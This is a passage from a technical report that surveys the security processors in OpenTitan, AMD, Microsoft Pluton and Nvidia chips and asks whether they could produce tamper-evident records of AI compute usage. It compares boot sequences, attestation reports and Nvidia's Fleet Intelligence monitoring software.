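| Main links to the host | I2C, SPI, UART, USB | Mailboxes, a data-copying engine, a port to the chip's control network |
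| Sleep | Most of the chip can shut off | Light sleep only |

Darjeeling has no flash because the manufacturing processes for large, fast chips rarely offer it. Its firmware has to be loaded from outside the block after each restart, and a meter's running total would probably have to be stored outside too. But OpenTitan expects an integrated root of trust to be always on, as a meter should be.

Other parts of the chip send requests to Darjeeling through nine mailboxes. OpenTitan's *Mailbox Technical Specification* sets out how each exchange goes:

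1. Darjeeling's firmware tells the mailbox hardware which parts of Darjeeling's own memory to use as the inbox and the outbox.
2. Another processor on the chip passes a request to the mailbox, which writes it into the inbox.
3. The mailbox interrupts Ibex once the whole request has arrived.
4. Darjeeling's firmware collects the request, does the work and puts a response in the outbox.
5. The mailbox signals that the response is ready. The other processor reads it, and the mailbox resets.

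Darjeeling exchanges messages with controllers elsewhere on the chip through a mailbox that follows a protocol from the PCIe standard. Neither side needs access to the other's memory or bus, so a compromised controller cannot use the mailbox to read Darjeeling's secrets or alter its code.

But, as with Caliptra's mailbox, only the rest of the chip can start an exchange, so a meter that relied on it would have to wait for the chipmaker's own firmware to send a count.

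Darjeeling has two other ways to reach the chip. A DMA controller copies data between Darjeeling and the rest of the chip and can hash it on the way. Ibex can send read and write requests through a port to a control network, where the chipmaker may attach shared blocks. Filters limit which addresses those requests can reach. If a chipmaker attached the accelerator's counters to this network, Ibex could read them without going through other firmware. Darjeeling can also receive interrupts from outside, so a counter could signal that it was about to overflow.

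This gives Darjeeling a clear advantage over the first-generation Caliptra core, which could not start transfers on the chip's bus. Its advantage over the Caliptra subsystem is smaller, because the subsystem's MCU also connects to the chip's internal network. Neither Darjeeling nor the Caliptra subsystem comes with a connection to the counters, so the chipmaker decides whether they are accessible.

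Darjeeling's private working memory is half the size of Earl Grey's, and Ibex can run code from the 1 MiB of memory shared over the control network. If the metering application ran there, the chipmaker would also have to stop every other block on the network from writing to that memory.

Darjeeling's public design is also less mature. OpenTitan develops it on a side branch and offers it as is. According to the datasheet, the filtering logic for outgoing requests is still in development and some internal connections are missing. A chipmaker would need to finish this work before relying on the port for metering.

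### Which products contain OpenTitan

Google and lowRISC announced OpenTitan in November 2019. Engineers froze the circuit design of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip in June 2023, and the project's timeline lists validated silicon in February 2024. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton began fabricating the production version in February 2025. Google expected Chromebooks to carry it later that year, but according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first ones went on sale in March 2026. By then, the project was running more than 40,000 tests on the design every night.

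OpenTitan chips have taken longer to reach Google's datacenters than to reach Chromebooks. In February 2025, Google said that datacenter deployment would follow shortly after the Chromebooks. In March 2026, it was preparing the chips for its datacenters and expected to deploy them "later this year".

That deployment has probably begun, but Google doesn't appear to have confirmed it. lowRISC describes OpenTitan as "In production for Google Chromebooks and datacentres", but that could just mean Nuvoton is making chips for the datacenters. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, a laboratory assessment, says more plainly that the production silicon is "integrated into servers and Chromebooks". However, OpenTitan's August 2026 list of commercial uses gave Chromebooks as the only example for Earl Grey.

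Darjeeling's record is shorter. lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023) describes an early release that lowRISC and the security company zeroRISC published in November 2023. In October 2025, Rivos announced that it had provisioned chips with a Darjeeling-based root of trust. Provisioning means writing each chip's secrets and identity into it during production, so Rivos had working silicon by then. lowRISC says that Rivos uses Darjeeling in production server chips, but that outsiders cannot buy the chips on the open market.

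OpenTitan's partners are also working on a third design, Peppermint, for wearables and other small devices. OpenTitan planned the design work for the second half of 2026, and software and verification for the first half of 2027. Peppermint will stay in a low-power state most of the time and wake only for security tasks, so it is poorly suited to continuous metering.

### Does any AI accelerator contain it?

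No company appears to have announced an AI accelerator on sale that contains OpenTitan. The closest case is Rivos, which planned to combine server processors with what it called a Data Parallel Accelerator, a GPU-like processor for large language models, according to The Next Platform's *Meta Buys Rivos To Accelerate Compute Engine Engineering*. Hayter told The Stack that Rivos builds OpenTitan into each chiplet, one of the smaller pieces of silicon in a large chip, so that the chiplets can check one another.

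If the chips that Rivos provisioned in October 2025 included the accelerator, then an AI accelerator with an integrated OpenTitan has existed, at least in small numbers. But neither lowRISC nor OpenTitan mentions an accelerator when describing those chips.

Meta then acquired Rivos and its design, as Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025) first reported that September. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) reported that Meta went on to cancel Olympus, the chip that was to use Rivos's GPU design. Phoebe, a new project with Rivos technology, is due to send its finished design to the factory in 2028, though some people inside Meta believe the company could eventually cancel that too. Meta does not appear to have said whether Phoebe will contain OpenTitan.

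Google designs its own AI accelerators, the TPUs, but its announced datacenter plan involves Nuvoton's Earl Grey chips. Google could put an Earl Grey chip on the same board as a TPU, but as a meter it would have all the limits of a separate chip.

### Shared blocks, and servers with both

Caliptra's engineers reuse some of OpenTitan's hardware blocks, so an accelerator with Caliptra could contain parts of OpenTitan without containing the complete design. Google and lowRISC both mention this reuse but don't name the blocks. The reused blocks are most likely the encryption, hashing and random-number blocks that CHIPS Alliance lists in Caliptra's hardware specification, since these closely match OpenTitan's. The Caliptra subsystem also has a life cycle controller and a fuse controller (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and OpenTitan has equivalents of both.

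None of these shared blocks would help to count computation, but they mean that OpenTitan and Caliptra are not fully independent. Testing a shared block for one project also helps the other, though a flaw in that block could affect both. A verifier who wanted the two roots of trust to check each other would have to allow for this.

A server could use both OpenTitan and Caliptra. According to SemiAnalysis, Google, Microsoft, Dell and HPE were already putting a separate root-of-trust chip in their servers in 2022, and Caliptra was meant to add a root of trust inside each processor. CHIPS Alliance expects a chip that uses Caliptra in passive mode to get its firmware updates and recovery from an external root of trust, such as a discrete one on the board, and Earl Grey could fill that role.

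For metering, Caliptra could sign the accelerator's counts with a key that never leaves the accelerator. Earl Grey could collect the signed records, keep them in flash and note any interval for which no record arrived. It could check Caliptra's signatures, so the wiring between the two would not need to be secure.

Earl Grey 2, the successor to Earl Grey, would fit this arrangement better. OpenTitan is adding I3C, a newer and faster relative of I2C that the current chip lacks. Caliptra's subsystem can receive its firmware over I3C. OpenTitan is also adding post-quantum signing and replacing flash with 2 MiB of a newer kind of permanent memory. One chip on the board could then deliver Caliptra's firmware, collect its usage records and sign its own reports with post-quantum keys. lowRISC expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027.

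## What do AMD's Secure Processor and Microsoft's Pluton do, and which chips have them?

AMD's Secure Processor and Microsoft's Pluton are both hardware roots of trust. AMD puts a Secure Processor in every chip it designs, including the GPUs it sells for AI. Microsoft first used Pluton in game consoles and small connected devices, then brought it to Windows PCs. Some AMD laptop chips contain both, but no datacenter accelerator appears to contain Pluton.

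Both designs are proprietary, so a verifier cannot study their circuits as it could study those of Caliptra or OpenTitan.

### The Secure Processor in AMD's CPUs

The Secure Processor is a small Arm processor inside a larger AMD chip. AMD originally called it the Platform Security Processor (PSP), and AMD's *Glossary of Terms* still lists both names. According to WikiChip's *AMD SP*, AMD introduced it in 2013 as a 32-bit Cortex-A5 core with TrustZone, Arm's feature for keeping secure code apart from ordinary code on one processor. AMD (2025) says every system on chip and application-specific chip it designs has one.

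Google (2022) described how it works in a security review of the third generation of EPYC, AMD's line of server CPUs. A server starts in this order:

1. The Secure Processor runs the code in its ROM.
2. The ROM code authenticates a larger bootloader, stored outside the chip, and loads it.
3. Small programs for that particular platform run on top of the bootloader and initialise the silicon.
4. The bootloader checks the BIOS code, which is the first code that the main x86 cores will run.
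5. The bootloader releases the x86 cores, and the server starts normally.

The main cores therefore cannot run until the Secure Processor allows it. The Secure Processor keeps working afterwards. Google found that the processor has direct access to the server's main memory, 8 MiB of which is reserved for its use, and that it manages the memory encryption keys.

James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, took part in the review. He pointed out that AMD can add security features in firmware because the Secure Processor is a general-purpose processor (Forshaw, 2022). A compute meter could be one of those features. He also warned that a flaw in such complex firmware could compromise everything the Secure Processor manages.

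### Its work for encrypted virtual machines

A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one server under a hypervisor, a program that can normally read all of their memory. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) prevents this by having the memory hardware encrypt each virtual machine's memory with its own key. The Secure Processor handles the keys. Once the server is running, the Secure Processor's bootloader mostly waits for SEV commands and passes them to a separate SEV application.

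In the newer version, SEV-SNP, the customer's software inside the virtual machine can also request a signed report from the Secure Processor. The request includes a value the software chooses, such as a verifier's nonce. The report contains this value, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and the version of the Secure Processor's firmware.

Of the Secure Processor's current jobs, signing SEV attestation reports is the most like producing a usage record, because the processor signs a statement about a customer's workload on request, long after the server has started. SEV also protects the customer from the company that owns and runs the server, and a meter would have to be secure against the owner too. But SEV doesn't count any work, and it runs on the CPU, while most AI computing happens on the GPU.

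StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports that AMD's 2026 CPUs add post-quantum algorithms to the root of trust, as well as Device Provenance, a manufacturing history that the chip can attest to. Venice will be among the first AMD products with Device Provenance. If AMD brought it to GPUs, a verifier could use it to check that the chip behind a usage record was genuine.

### The Secure Processor in AMD's GPUs

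An AMD GPU has its own Secure Processor (PSP), separate from the one in the server's CPU. Its main job is to oversee the GPU's other controllers. According to the Linux kernel documentation for amdgpu, AMD's Linux GPU driver, the PSP handles security policy for the chip, runs trusted applications, and validates and loads the firmware of other blocks.

This gives it more control than Caliptra has in passive mode, because the Secure Processor is itself the chipmaker's controller.

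The System Management Unit (SMU), another GPU controller that would matter for metering, manages power for the whole chip and sets its clocks and voltages. Petrie proposed metering clock cycles, and AMD might well use the SMU to count them because it already controls the clocks. If the Secure Processor validates the SMU's firmware, as the documentation implies, an owner would have to defeat that check before the SMU could run code that reported false figures.

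A metering program could also run on the Secure Processor as a trusted application. On Linux, the driver loads these applications onto the processor from files on the host computer, so an owner could leave the meter out. AMD could prevent this by putting the meter in the firmware that the GPU needs to start, which is stored in the graphics card's flash memory.

The PSP can raise events without waiting for a request. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dGPU firmware flashing*, the driver has a system for handling these events. A metering application could use something similar to notify the host that a usage record is ready.

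The same page lists controls for a Peak Tops Limiter, which let users turn it on or off and choose which number formats it should favour. "Tops" usually stands for trillions of operations per second, a common measure of AI computing speed. The Linux kernel documentation takes this list from the source file for the PSP part of the driver, which suggests that the Secure Processor helps set the limit.

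If so, AMD already has firmware that limits how fast a GPU can compute. A licensing scheme that slowed chips down would need a similar control that the owner could not switch off. But the limiter isn't a meter, because it caps speed without keeping a total of the compute used.

### What AMD says about its Instinct accelerators

AMD (2026) lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity and Attestation" for the MI350P, a plug-in card in its Instinct line of datacenter accelerators. AMD advertises the same features for the whole MI350 series, along with protection for the links between GPUs.

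The DICE identity matters most for metering because it would tie the key that signs usage records to the chip's firmware. AMD's brochures describe it in only one sentence, but a verifier would need to know which pieces of firmware the key depends on, and especially whether they would include the metering code.

AMD (2026) launched the MI400 series in July with secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. The series has two models, the MI455X for large AI systems and the MI430X, due in 2027, for scientific computing and government AI projects. AMD says in its white paper on the MI455X that the chip has a silicon root of trust that supports the attestation protocol SPDM. The paper also describes a trusted execution environment, a protected area for running a customer's code and processing their data.

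That environment works with Trusted I/O, which extends the protection of encrypted virtual machines to devices such as GPUs. Before a virtual machine gives a GPU access to its private memory, it can check the GPU's identity and firmware. So the MI455X has to prove what it is running to a party that doesn't trust the host computer. A verifier of usage records would need the same proof, along with a figure for the amount of usage.

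The MI455X's layout would make that number harder to get. The chip package contains eight compute dies, and an operator can split the GPU into as many as eight partitions for different virtual machines. A meter would have to collect counts from all eight dies, because reading only the dies in one partition could miss up to seven-eighths of the GPU's work.

### Does Caliptra replace any of this?

AMD helped found Caliptra, and its technology chief, Mark Papermaster, has named it among the open consortia that AMD leads, according to Converge Digest's *History Shows That Open Ecosystems Win*. But AMD does not mention Caliptra in its MI350P brochure or its MI455X white paper, and it does not appear to have said publicly that any Instinct accelerator contains it. Support for DICE and SPDM does not show that a chip contains Caliptra, which uses both, because they are open standards that AMD could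 also build into its own Secure Processor.

Caliptra probably has not replaced the Secure Processor altogether, since AMD still said in 2025 that every chip it designs contains a Secure Processor. AMD launched the MI455X 15 months after the release of Caliptra 2.0, the first version with subsystem mode, which is very little time to design a large chip around that version.

If Caliptra is there, it probably sits beside the Secure Processor in passive mode. The Secure Processor would still check and load firmware, and Caliptra would hold the identity keys and sign reports. That would help a verifier only a little, because the compute count would still come from AMD's closed firmware.

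### The Secure Processor as a meter

The Secure Processor's main advantage as a meter is that it is already inside the accelerator and runs before the other controllers. It can also run extra applications. AMD could probably add a meter to it with less new hardware than a chipmaker would need to integrate OpenTitan, provided that the Secure Processor can access the counters, which AMD's public documents do not establish.

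The disadvantage of AMD's Secure Processor is that outsiders cannot freely inspect it. AMD would write the metering code, and WikiChip describes the existing code as closed-source and signed by AMD. A verifier would therefore have to trust AMD or a reviewer to whom AMD had given access.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* reported that Google's researchers worked with AMD's firmware team for five years, with access to its source code, and found 19 vulnerabilities, which AMD fixed. AMD still publishes fixes for flaws in the Secure Processor, including some in May 2026. The joint review covered server CPUs, so it provides little evidence about the GPU firmware that a meter would depend on.

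Google is also one of AMD's largest potential customers, and a foreign government that wanted to check usage records would have much less leverage. AMD might accept an independent laboratory more easily. In AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), security architect Nathan Nadarajah says the company already brings in outside reviewers through S.A.F.E., an Open Compute Project programme for independent hardware and firmware reviews.

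Anyone reviewing the source code would also have to show that it matches the code on the chip, for example by compiling the firmware and comparing its hash with the one in an attestation quote.

Nadarajah also says that GPU security began with copy protection, when GPUs started decoding high-definition films in the early 2000s. Copy protection has to resist tampering by the GPU's owner, as a compute meter would. But a film studio can accept a closed system if it trusts the GPU's maker, while a government verifying an agreement may trust neither the maker nor the owner.

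### Pluton, from game consoles to PCs

Pluton also began with copy protection. ITPro's *What is the Microsoft Pluton security processor?* traces it to the 2013 Xbox One console, which Microsoft wanted to protect from hackers and make less able to run pirated games. AMD made the console's main chip, and according to Tom's Hardware, Pluton uses technology that AMD pioneered in its custom Xbox processors. Microsoft then used Pluton in Azure Sphere, its system for securing small internet-connected devices.

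Microsoft designs Pluton and writes its software, and its partners AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build it into their processors. Microsoft announced Pluton for Windows PCs in November 2020. In January 2022, Microsoft's *Chip to cloud security* (2022) introduced one of the first PCs to have it, a Lenovo laptop with an AMD Ryzen 6000 processor.

On a PC, Pluton can act as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is often a separate chip, so an attacker with physical access to the PC can tap the wires between the TPM and the processor. Pluton is on the processor die, where keys are harder to reach. PC makers can use Pluton as the TPM, use another TPM, or let the customer choose, according to BetaNews' *Inside Pluton*.

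Microsoft lists the processors that have Pluton:

| Maker | Processors |
|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000 and 9000; Ryzen AI |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V; Core Ultra Series 3; Core Series 3 |
| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3; Snapdragon X |

All of these are PC processors, and Microsoft lists them only for devices that run Windows 11. The list includes no server CPUs, datacenter GPUs or other datacenter accelerators.

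Pluton shares a chip with a small AI accelerator in many recent laptops. Microsoft requires Copilot+ PCs to have an accelerator that can perform at least 40 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one laptop would need almost 8,000 years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. AMD's MI455X has a peak speed about 500 times higher in 8-bit formats. Even a perfect meter in every Windows laptop would therefore provide almost no information about the training of large models.

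### What Microsoft uses in its datacenters

In its datacenters, Microsoft divides the work that Pluton does on a PC among several parts. An earlier one was Project Cerberus, a root of trust for secure boot that Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Ignite 2024* (2024) describes. Kelly named five parts of Azure's hardware security at Hot Chips in 2025, and Pluton was not among them:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
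| Azure Integrated HSM | Protects encryption keys inside each server |
| Datacenter Secure Control Module | Manages the server and acts as its root of trust |
| Confidential Computing | Keeps customers' data in a protected hardware environment during processing |
| Azure Boost | Takes over networking and storage, and separates management from customers' data |
| Caliptra | Open-source root of trust inside individual chips |

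The Integrated HSM (hardware security module) does the most to protect keys. It generates, stores and uses them inside one tamper-resistant chip, so they never appear in the server's memory. Microsoft says in *Enforcing trust and transparency* that it has released the chip's firmware as open source, along with an outside audit report.

An Integrated HSM could sign a server's usage records and protect the signing key from almost anyone with access to the machine. But it is outside the accelerator, so, like OpenTitan's Earl Grey, it would have to accept whatever counts the accelerator sent.

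Microsoft also has its own AI accelerator, Maia 200, designed for running models rather than training them. Microsoft's *Maia 200* says the chip connects to Azure's central management system, which provides security, telemetry and diagnostics. Microsoft therefore already collects data on Maia's activity for its own purposes. Caliptra would be an obvious root of trust, since Microsoft co-founded the project, but it is unclear whether Maia 200 contains it.

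Maia also removes the safeguard of an outside vendor. If Microsoft buys a GPU from AMD, AMD has no obvious reason to help Microsoft under-report its computing, apart from wanting to keep a customer. With Maia, Microsoft is both vendor and owner, so its own engineers would write the meter and hold the keys, and a verifier would have much more reason to insist on an open design.

### Pluton's firmware as a precedent

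Pluton isn't in the machines that an AI meter would need to cover, but Microsoft's way of running it could be useful to whoever builds one. Since 2024, Microsoft has moved Pluton on new AMD and Intel chips to firmware written largely in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Microsoft says its engineers added x86 support to Tock, an operating system that also runs on OpenTitan and Caliptra's MCU, so that the firmware could run on Intel's security hardware. A metering application for Tock could in principle run on Pluton, OpenTitan and Caliptra's MCU, although each chip would need its own driver for the counters.

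Microsoft can also update Pluton's firmware through Windows Update, so it can fix a bug or add a feature without waiting for each PC maker to release its own update. When a PC powers on, Pluton loads its firmware from the flash memory on the motherboard. If Windows Update has delivered a newer version, Windows loads that one during startup.

A compute meter would probably need regular updates too, because engineers would find bugs in the counting code and developers might move to number formats that the code didn't count properly. A vendor that could update only the firmware in flash memory would have to wait for cloud companies to install each new version across many thousands of accelerators.

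Pluton's way of updating firmware would work poorly for metering on accelerators. Windows loads the new firmware at startup, but an accelerator may run for weeks without restarting, which could delay an update. Updates also depend on the operating system, which the owner controls, so an owner could block a version that fixes a known counting error and keep using the old copy in flash. The verifier would have to set a minimum firmware version and reject usage records from older ones.

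## Which security processors do Nvidia's accelerators already contain?

Nvidia's datacenter GPUs contain three processors that matter for metering. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the root of trust for the chip's boot, the Secure Processor (SEC2) handles protected data and attestation, and the GPU System Processor (GSP) runs much of the driver's work. Together they can prove which firmware a GPU is running. Nvidia's monitoring software tracks how busy each GPU is, but no Nvidia GPU appears to sign a record of its work.

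Nvidia publishes the source code of some attestation tools and of its driver's kernel modules, which run in the host computer's operating system, but the firmware inside the GPU is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what Nvidia doesn't publish in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to the open driver, watched it start an H100 GPU and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and Rubin, so some details may have changed.

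Nvidia's confidential-computing mode gives a customer's work on the GPU the kind of protection that AMD's SEV gives a virtual machine on the CPU.

| Processor | Main jobs | Hardware | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP | Checks and starts the GSP's firmware | RISC-V microcontroller with its own boot ROM | The driver's side of the start sequence |
| SEC2 | Decrypts incoming data, checks commands, probably signs attestation reports | RISC-V microcontroller that can decrypt but not encrypt | Patents, and the driver code that sends it work |
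| GSP | Initialises the GPU, manages its resources, negotiates session keys | RISC-V microcontroller with encryption hardware | The driver's side of the command interface; the firmware only as a binary file |

### Starting the chip

The GSP's firmware is not stored on the GPU. It comes with the driver, so the host computer has to deliver it at each start, and the FSP makes sure that the host delivers the right code. Gu and colleagues describe this sequence for Hopper:

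1. The FSP's boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip security controller, the CEC1736, checks it too.
2. The driver copies the GSP's firmware into ordinary system memory. It sends the FSP the address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first piece of that firmware, verifies Nvidia's signature and lets it run.
4. The first piece loads the main GSP firmware, verifies it and starts it.
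5. The GSP negotiates encryption keys with the driver.

SEC2 starts after the GSP, but the handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. The driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, which only the FSP did before.

This arrangement could help Nvidia add a meter to chips it has already sold. Nvidia could write metering code for the GSP and ship it in an ordinary driver release, and the signature check would stop an owner from editing the code.

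Besides the root of trust in the GPU, Nvidia fits external ones on some systems for the management controller, the CPU's boot firmware and the NVSwitch chips that connect GPUs. Each supplies measurements of itself and of the component it protects. A verifier could use these measurements to check the components around a GPU, but none of these roots of trust counts computation.

### Which processor signs?

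Gu and colleagues found conflicting accounts of which processor produces the attestation report. In a 2023 conference talk, Nvidia said the FSP produces it, but the company's patents describe SEC2 doing so. According to the patents, Nvidia burns a device identity key into each chip during manufacture, and only SEC2 can access it. However, the certificate for that key corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which suggests the GSP is involved too.

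Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security, because all these processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for protecting a customer's data, but the choice matters a little more for a meter. If the GSP did the counting and SEC2 held the signing key, the total would have to pass between them, and a verifier would want to know what else could write to that path.

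SEC2's other jobs are better documented. It decrypts data that the customer's virtual machine sends, checks the signatures on some commands before the GPU executes them, and wipes memory that customers have finished with. SEC2 therefore handles some of the GPU's work as it arrives, but Nvidia doesn't describe it as counting that work.

### The GSP and its commands

The GSP is the most likely place for metering code because it runs for as long as the GPU is in use and already manages the chip's resources. Whether its firmware can read suitable performance counters is a separate question.

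The driver controls the GSP through remote procedure calls, which are requests to run a particular function and return the result. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command. A metering request could be added as another, but it would need careful design.

In confidential-computing mode, the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of each call but leave most of the surrounding information readable, including the pointers that mark which calls each side has processed. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the host could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or omit calls. This is another reason for a meter to use its own timer to decide when to count, and to use calls only to report the result.

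Confidential computing also hides most of the GPU's registers from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the 16 MB register window of an H100 with the mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero, and only 1,042 returned a nonzero value that wasn't an error. They couldn't determine what most of those 1,042 registers did, because Nvidia doesn't publish its register specifications. A meter's counters would need the same kind of protection, against writes as well as reads.

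Newer generations extend the protection beyond a single chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs as well as PCIe traffic to the host. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that Nvidia had announced confidential computing for Rubin across a whole rack. Large groups of Nvidia GPUs therefore already authenticate one another's traffic, though this does not meter compute.

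### What an attestation report contains

A verifier starts with a chain of five certificates: Nvidia's root certificate, then one each for the GPU model, the provisioning step at manufacture, the individual device, and the key that signs reports. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies the others, and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

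As in DICE, the GPU derives the signing key by mixing its fused secret with certain firmware measurements. Gu and colleagues don't say exactly which firmware these measurements cover, but metering would require them to cover the meter's own code.

The GPU then returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of something such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and VBIOS version (the VBIOS is the firmware in the GPU's flash memory). Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything that the company's verification software can conclude from this exchange. Leaving out the checks on the certificates and reference files themselves, the list comes to this:

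| Item | What a verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Hardware model and device identifier | Which GPU signed the report |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | Which reference values apply |
| Result of the measurement comparison | Whether the firmware and settings match a release that Nvidia approves |
| Secure-boot status | Whether the chip enforces signature checks at start |
| Debug status | Whether anyone has enabled the chip's debugging features |
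| Nonce | That the report is fresh |
| Identifiers for links to NVSwitch chips (optional) | Which switches the GPU connects to |

The list includes no operations, clock cycles, bytes moved, energy or hours of use. A GPU that had trained a model for a month and one that had sat idle could return reports that differed only in their device identifiers, nonces and signatures. Nvidia doesn't appear to publish a description of all 64 records, so one of them could conceivably hold a usage figure. But the software checks records by matching them against fixed values, which a running total would never match. Nvidia would have to add a new field to report usage.

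The report also leaves out the kernel driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user says attestation still passed after they loaded a modified kernel module. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver. Confidential computing customers can check the driver through the CPU's attestation of the virtual machine. The GPU's signature would therefore cover metering code in the GSP's firmware but not in the driver.

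An honest owner's GPU can also fail the check. Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, and Nvidia warns that this changes the measurements, so older drivers reject a GPU that works properly. A regime that treated every failed attestation as cheating would wrongly accuse some owners.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring software looks more like a meter than anything in the attestation report. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia presented it as an opt-in service for monitoring large groups of GPUs. It became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, and works like this:

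1. The operator of a datacenter installs a small program, the agent, on each GPU server and enrols it with Nvidia's cloud service.
2. The agent collects each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory use and errors, and sends them to the service.
3. Once a day, or on demand, the agent asks the GPU for a signed attestation report. Nvidia's attestation service compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

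The GPU signs the report in step 3, but Nvidia does not describe any GPU signature on the figures in step 2, which a meter would need. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the signed check works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper GPUs can report their temperature and utilisation to the service but cannot use it to prove their integrity.

The operator can stop the agent, switch off individual parts of it or cancel its enrolment, using commands listed in Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual. The agent is open source, so customers can see what it collects, but they can also easily alter it. An owner could change it to halve every utilisation figure. The daily integrity check would probably still pass, because it examines the GPU's firmware and not the agent. The altered agent would also appear to be working normally to Nvidia's service,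 which, according to the *release notes*, judges whether an agent is running by a signal that the agent itself sends.

According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period. A customer could shorten it to hide a training run.

None of this is a flaw in a tool for maintaining GPUs, because an operator who wants to find overheating chips has no reason to falsify their temperatures. The same figures are weak evidence when the operator would benefit from changing them.

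### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia originally planned to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within a 10-millisecond round trip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

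This works only if the answer must come from the chip itself. Otherwise, an owner could run the agent on a server in an approved country and forward each request to a smuggled GPU elsewhere. The GPU would sign a genuine report, and only a tight limit on reply time would reveal the forwarding.

It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence does this today. The published guides describe location as a "compute zone", a label for a group of machines at one site. In version 1.1, customers assigned the label in the dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, the agent has supplied it since version 1.4.2, and the operator chooses it when enrolling the agent. Because the owner chooses the label in both cases, it cannot prove much about where the chip is.

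Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software has nevertheless become a compliance tool. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use the software so that customers can verify the identity and location of their products for US export audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, a small share of the millions it has sold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the announcement followed new US rules on remote access to advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia is also continuing its physical inspections of customers' sites.

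The requirement makes the software more useful as evidence, even without any change to its code. Where enrolment is compulsory, Nvidia has a reason to investigate a GPU that stops reporting, which it did not have when enrolment was voluntary. But an owner can avoid prompting an investigation by continuing to send reports with false figures, and the requirement covers a GPU's identity and location, not how much computing it does.

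### What a tamper-evident version would need

Nvidia can already identify a GPU, check its firmware remotely and collect data from thousands of machines. To meter compute, it would have to move the counting from the agent into firmware that the GPU measures, and have the GPU sign the total together with a nonce. The agent would then not need to be trustworthy to deliver the record, because any alteration would invalidate the signature. An owner could still withhold a record.

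This would be a smaller project than designing a root of trust from scratch, but Nvidia might not want to take it on. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about possible backdoors, and in December 2025 Nvidia said publicly that its GPUs have no kill switch and that the data its servers receive is "read only", according to a Reuters report in The Star. A signed usage record would be consistent with both statements because it would only report usage. Offline licensing would be much harder to reconcile with them, because a chip that stops working when its licence expires has something very like a kill switch.

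### Does any Nvidia chip contain Caliptra?

Nvidia helped to found Caliptra, but neither Nvidia nor CHIPS Alliance appears to have named an Nvidia accelerator that contains it.

Hopper almost certainly doesn't contain Caliptra. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, before the Caliptra project had released any hardware design, and Gu and colleagues found Nvidia's own processors in every step of the start sequence except the optional check by the Microchip part. Blackwell probably doesn't contain it either, since Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, a month after Caliptra 1.0. Rubin is the first generation whose dates make Caliptra plausible. Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026, nine months after Caliptra 2.0, so any Caliptra block in it would more likely be a 1.x version in passive mode than the full subsystem. In that case, as with AMD's accelerators, the count in a usage record would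 still come from the vendor's closed firmware.

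## Can a root of trust see how much computing the accelerator does?

A root of trust cannot directly observe an accelerator's compute units, so it can only report a count made by other hardware. Accelerators already have counters that come close to what a meter needs. The harder part is getting a reading to the root of trust over a path the owner cannot interfere with.

### What accelerators already count

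According to Ansari, the RAND Corporation found that Nvidia's H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. RAND suggested adapting them for governance, with extra logic to cap the totals at a licensed limit. Rohlf (2024) describes the same idea, with the GPU also reporting its usage to the licensor.

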